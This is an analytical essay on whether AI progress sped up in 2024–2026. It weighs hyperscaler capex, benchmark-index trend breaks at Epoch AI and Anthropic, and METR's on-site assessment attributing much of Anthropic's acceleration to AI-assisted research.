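Nobody has a good estimate of λ alone. If it is 0.5, the gradual part takes twice as long.

Even the first step would be less sudden in practice, because the model assumes that labs use new compute instantly. It takes four to 16 months to go from paying for chips to releasing a model trained on them. New methods take longer, since the lab has to run an experiment, repeat it at larger scales, and then train a model with the result. Labs also receive their chips over many quarters. Progress should therefore speed up gradually over a year or two after a spending surge.

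The jump of almost 5 points on the ECI in September 2024 doesn't fit that pattern. At the rate Ho and colleagues measured within the LLaMA families, it would have taken a little over three times the training compute, all at once. A new method explains the jump much better than more chips would, since o1's pretraining loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's.

### How long a change in slope takes to detect

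Spending could still have a modest effect that is too small to detect. If the doubling time of the time horizon fell overnight from 7 months to 4.3, the best model's horizon six months later would be only 1.45 times what the old trend predicted, and the gap would take 11 months to reach a factor of two. METR (2026) puts the historical error in a single model's time horizon at about a factor of two in either direction, and more for recent models.

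Several models together give a better estimate than one. If a record-setting model appears every two months and each measurement has the error METR describes, a line fitted to the new models needs about a year of data before its slope clearly differs from the old one. It needs about two years if the slope is only 25% steeper, which is about what 5.6-fold compute growth would produce. The wait could be shorter if the errors are similar from model to model, since they would partly cancel out, and longer if the slope changes gradually.

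The ECI is somewhat more precise, but not precise enough to detect a small change quickly. After a year of data on Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, METR estimated that their scores on the company's version of the index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analyzing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If the interval were proportionally as wide around an estimate of 1.25, it would include 1, which means no change in pace.

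The much quicker detections in Ho and colleagues' simulations came with a false-alarm rate of 38%. At that rate, a detection multiplies the odds that progress has really accelerated by about 2.6 if the method catches every real acceleration, and by less if it misses some.

If the chips that companies paid for in January 2024 made the time-horizon trend 25% steeper, they would first take time to affect a released model, and detecting the change would then take two years of data. The change would therefore not be detectable until between mid-2026 and mid-2027. By then, AI had begun to speed up research and OpenAI's pretraining was improving again, and either could steepen the trend by as much.

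## Spending in 2026 and the dispute over a second acceleration

The four hyperscalers plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, about five times as much as in 2023. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before on the AECI, the company's own version of the capabilities index. Epoch AI's public index, which covers all the major developers, shows no such doubling, so people disagree about whether AI progress sped up a second time after 2024. They disagree even more about the cause, which could be one very large training run, better training methods, more chips for experiments, or AI models doing part of the research.

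### What $740 billion buys at 2026 prices

Fortune reported the four companies' plans for 2026 in October:

| Company | 2025 capex, $ billion | Plan for 2026, $ billion | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 134.7 | about 220 | 63% |
| Alphabet | 91–93 | up to 205 | 123% |
| Microsoft | 116–120 | about 170 | 44% |
| Meta | 70–72 | up to 145 | 104% |
| Total | 416 | up to 740 | 78% |

The 2025 figures for Alphabet and Meta are their forecasts from October of that year, and Microsoft's is the total minus the other companies' figures. Fitzgerald's range of $720–740 billion for 2026 would mean spending grows 73–78%, compared with 66% in 2025. Microsoft's $5 billion cut in October made little difference.

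Higher prices explain part of the increase. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of a planned $190 billion to more expensive components, so it was paying 15% more for the same purchases. (This plan and the $170 billion in the table may cover different 12-month periods.) Equipment prices must have risen by more than 15%, since much of the budget goes to buildings. If equipment is half the budget, its price rose by about a third.

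Memory has been especially scarce. The few manufacturers that make the stacked memory in AI chips also make the memory in phones, laptops and ordinary servers, and stacked memory takes more silicon per gigabyte. When they switch production to AI customers, they make less ordinary memory, and its price rises too. A new memory factory takes years to build, so for now buyers are bidding for a supply that can't grow much.

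If all four companies faced the same 15% price increase as Microsoft, their 2026 plans would be worth $626–643 billion at the old prices, or 50–55% more than in 2025. By that measure, spending growth slowed in 2026, although it sped up in unadjusted dollars. The estimate is rough, because the other companies may have better supply contracts and prices may already have been rising in 2025. Newer chips also provide more compute for the money. Until 2025, each dollar of capex bought about 45% more AI compute every year, and a 15% price increase would cut that gain to about 26%.

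Labs that rent their chips have also faced higher prices. The price of computing power had been falling by about 30% a year, but Todd found in the spring of 2026 that it had risen 30% in four months. Anthropic's spending on compute therefore grew faster than its supply of compute that year.

Spending is likely to rise again in 2027, judging by Oracle's forecast of $90–95 billion for the fiscal year that ends in May and by the many leases that hyperscalers have signed but not yet begun.

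### No clear second break in the public index

Between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5, the record on Epoch AI's index rose at almost the same pace before GPT-5 as after it, but that comparison depends on splitting the period at GPT-5. Here is the same calculation with other record-setting models as the dividing point, using scores from Epoch AI:

| Dividing point | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
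|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 14.8 | 14.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 12.8 | 18.2 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 13.9 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 14.8 | 15.0 | 1.0 |

GPT-5 Pro came two months after GPT-5 and beat it by only 0.3 points, which left the record about 2 points below Epoch AI's trend line. Splitting the period at that low point makes progress look slower before it and faster after it. GPT-5.2 Pro brought the record back to the line in December, and the acceleration disappears if the period is split there instead.

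The comparison also depends on when the first period starts. If it starts with o1 in December 2024 instead of o1-mini in September, the pace before GPT-5 falls to 11.5 points a year, and the pace afterward looks 1.3 times as fast. Measurement error adds more uncertainty, since the 90% interval for Fable 5's score allows a pace of anywhere from 13 to 23 points a year since GPT-5 Pro.

These data can still rule out a large change. If the industry's pace had doubled in October 2025, the record would have reached about 170 by June 2026. Fable 5 scored 162.5, and the top of its interval is only 165.8. An acceleration of 20% or 40% fits the scores about as well as no acceleration.

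Newer models don't change this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came closest to a new record, scoring 161.6 in July. By mid-August, when the data end, the trend line had reached 164.5, two points above the actual record. This small lull is well within the normal scatter. The data don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

Anthropic's own models look different. As nostalgebraist points out, their change of pace in late 2025 shows up in the public index, without any internal data:

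| Period | Anthropic's best model at start and end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3 Opus (126.5) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.8) | 15.5 |
| February to September 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.8) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (146.9) | 8.6 |
| September 2025 to June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (146.9) to Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 22.4 |

Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year over the first two periods combined, and 1.7 times as fast afterward. But seven slow months in 2025 lowered the earlier average, and the later pace was about 1.45 times as fast as in the first period alone. The speedup also depends heavily on Fable 5. If the calculation leaves out that model and ends with Opus 5, the recent pace falls to 18 points a year.

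About 3 of the 15.5 points Anthropic gained between September 2025 and June 2026 came from catching up with OpenAI. Anthropic's best model was 3 points behind the record at the start of that period and set the record at the end. Catching up is how Anthropic could speed up considerably while the industry's record stayed on its old trend.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, but did not release it to the public. Todd estimated that the model's gain on the AECI represented about six months of progress in two months. Anthropic found that the model scored 5.8 points above the trend line through the company's earlier models.

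The acceleration measured from this one model depends heavily on where the break is placed. When Anthropic put the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.9-fold. When it put the break at Opus 4.6, ten weeks later, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.3-fold. The later break gives a steeper slope because it spreads the jump over fewer months.

Todd thinks the most likely explanations for the jump are a fluke, catching up, or an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost users about five times as much as Anthropic's previous models, which suggests it was about five times larger. At the rate Ho and colleagues measured in the LLaMA models, training with five times the compute adds about 6 points on the index. The extra size alone could therefore account for the jump, in which case the pace could not last.

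Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and was only 1 point above the old trend line. This fits Todd's explanation, since Mythos was a larger kind of model than Opus. The result is weaker evidence against the idea that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because Mythos had existed too briefly to contribute much to Opus 4.7.

Anthropic gave another explanation. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without much help from AI. It kept the details secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of that research was about training a larger model. But under either explanation, AI assistance did not play a large role in the jump itself.

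After a single jump, the trend should have continued at a higher level with the same slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump was a defensible reading of Anthropic's public models but argues that the company's unreleased models rule it out. Adding the newest of these raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold.

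Some of these extra points add little independent evidence. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the AECI graph and noticed that two unreleased models had the same dates as public ones. Their scores differed from those of the public models by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new pace. dprkay suspects the unreleased and public models are different versions of the same underlying models. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the graph well, so some acceleration remains after allowing for the jump.

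Public models have since made the single-jump explanation harder to defend. According to the AECI scores in 机器之心's article, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 in February 2025. At the old pace of about 15 points a year, Anthropic would have reached 166 by early November 2026, or 172 with the Mythos jump added. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that month, scored 179.4. Either the rate of improvement has increased or there has been a second jump of about the same size.

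### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people according to Bot Mutiny, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

The team had unusually broad access, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Midway through the team's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable.

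METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free access to the company's models. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic's interests were mixed. It was about to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Fast progress would have appealed to investors and also strengthened the case for a slowdown.

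The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration on the AECI. The 95% interval for that estimate is 1.5 to 2.8, but it assumes one way of analyzing the data. Other choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the true acceleration could be below 1.5.

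Another internal number supports an estimated speedup close to twofold. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet twofold. Brinsa writes that the private version of that report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated from its figures that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. METR's researchers don't seem to have been looking for this result, since Mowshowitz says they had not expected a substantial acceleration.

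Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of what the team had found most informative, to protect information that the company said could help other AI developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the dispute.

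### Why the public and internal indexes disagree

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold. The public record also shows a 1.4-fold acceleration when split at GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, the month METR used. METR suggested two explanations for the drop. Earlier Claude models may have been better than their scores indicated, in which case Anthropic's true acceleration was smaller. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's scores the better guide to real ability.

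Anthropic's catching up with OpenAI probably explains part of the gap too. METR's comparison period includes the seven slow months in 2025 when Anthropic fell behind OpenAI, so Anthropic's later acceleration looks larger than the industry's. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

The two indexes also use different tests. Todd's best guess is that the AECI includes more programming and more tasks in which a model works independently, while at the top of the scale Epoch AI's index depends more on mathematics. If Anthropic's models have improved fastest at programming, its index will show a larger acceleration than Epoch AI's. The acceleration would still be real, but it may apply to fewer kinds of work than a general index suggests. Anthropic's newest scores are also less reliable because its models are approaching perfect scores on the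 tests.

Epoch AI and METR also date models differently. Epoch AI uses a model's release date, while METR used the day when most Anthropic employees could start using it. The internal series can therefore include models that the public won't see for months, or ever. If testing before release always took the same time, using internal dates would make every model earlier by the same amount. But if Anthropic has started keeping models internal for longer, the public index will show an acceleration late.

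A calibration error is a less likely explanation. According to Todd, Anthropic once calibrated its index by giving 130 points to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the June version. That makes scores hard to compare across the two indexes, but raising every score by the same amount or stretching the scale evenly doesn't change the ratio between the old and new slopes. In the AECI scores published in December, the June version has 130 points, so Anthropic seems to have corrected the mistake.

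### Chips, methods or AI researchers

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR had seen Anthropic's unpublished records of training compute.

A rough calculation supports METR. dprkay estimates that the AECI is now rising 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before. At the LLaMA rate, getting the extra 14 points from training compute alone would require multiplying compute by a further factor of more than 30 every year. A lab that had been increasing its training compute 4-fold a year would have to increase it more than 100-fold. Today's methods may gain more from each multiplication than the LLaMA models did, but probably not enough to make up the difference. The small training runs that Kaplan disclosed are also evidence against growth on that scale.

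METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Its reasons for the 80% figure are redacted, so outsiders can best test the estimate by asking whether AI could plausibly have helped that much.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much help it would take to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in this study or see the unredacted report. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If each contributed half of the old pace and compute kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If methods had contributed two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

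Cotra assumes that labor and experimental compute matter about equally in finding better methods. Researchers' output then has to grow by roughly the square of the speedup in research, so making research two to three times faster requires 4–9 times as much output. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which would be enough. But such estimates are unreliable. Todd cites an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them. A 12-fold gain may also be too small. In the spring, when Anthropic's staff reported a 4-fold gain from Mythos Preview, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times as much, or roughly 40-fold.

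The two estimates differ mainly in how much a shortage of experimental compute slows researchers. Data-center spending could still matter by easing that shortage, because METR's finding is about training compute. In the formula Tadepalli uses, making methods improve 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times the usual labor if experimental compute stays on its old path, but only 2.5 times if experimental compute also rises to 2.5 times its usual level.

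Tadepalli infers that experimental compute did rise, because Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand it. The company's much larger compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 is consistent with this. But higher prices explain part of the increase, another part probably went to serving customers, and the acceleration was already well under way by then.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws the opposite lesson. Davidson thinks progress doubled even though only labor sped up and compute growth did not. This would contradict the strongest claims that a shortage of compute cancels out any gain in labor, including the assumption in Whitfill and colleagues' model that compute alone determines how fast methods improve. However, Davidson assumes that experimental compute didn't speed up, which Tadepalli disputes. Davidson also thinks compute could become a bottleneck later. METR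 found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration in the next year, but the analysis behind that conclusion is also redacted.

Neither view explains how the acceleration began. Todd judged in the spring that AI had not helped researchers enough to explain the Mythos jump. nostalgebraist's explanation, that Anthropic expanded reinforcement learning on reasoning later than OpenAI did, fits the beginning better. Davidson also attributes some of the recent speedup to reinforcement learning, which produced more progress for the same effort. The most plausible account is that better training methods and a large model started the acceleration, and AI assistance then helped to sustain it. The 80% figure depends heavily on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

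### Which chips had reached the models

It takes four to 16 months to go from paying for chips to releasing a model trained on them. For an unreleased model, the delay is three to nine months, because it leaves out testing before release. These delays show which spending could have contributed:

| Model | Date | Payment dates of chips that could have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | May 2024 to May 2025 |
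| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | December 2024 to December 2025 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | February 2025 to February 2026 |
| An unreleased model | October 2026 | January to July 2026 |

The dates are rough limits for the newest chips in each case, and labs also kept using older ones. Mythos Preview was not released publicly, so if Anthropic spent little time testing it, it could have used chips from a month or more after its range ends.

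Timing therefore doesn't rule out data-center spending as a cause of the change in late 2025, although it did rule out the surge in capex as a cause of the April 2024 break. Even in the slow case, chips that companies paid for at the end of 2024 had been used for models released by April 2026, and chips from early 2025 for models released by that summer. Most of the $740 billion planned for 2026 came too late to affect models released by June of that year.

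But the spending that had already occurred grew at similar rates, 57% in 2024 and 66% in 2025. Growth that steady would keep the trend in AI ability straight unless labs changed how they used their share of the chips.

Anthropic might be an exception, because it gained a very large site, Amazon's New Carlisle campus, at about the right time. The campus opened in June 2025, and its computing power then grew at a rate of about 3-fold a year until March 2026, more slowly than Anthropic's compute spending had been growing. The opening could have given Anthropic a one-time boost in the second half of 2025, but the site's later expansion was too slow to double the pace of progress. Colossus 1, which Anthropic took over in late spring 2026, could have helped only the models from that summer onward.
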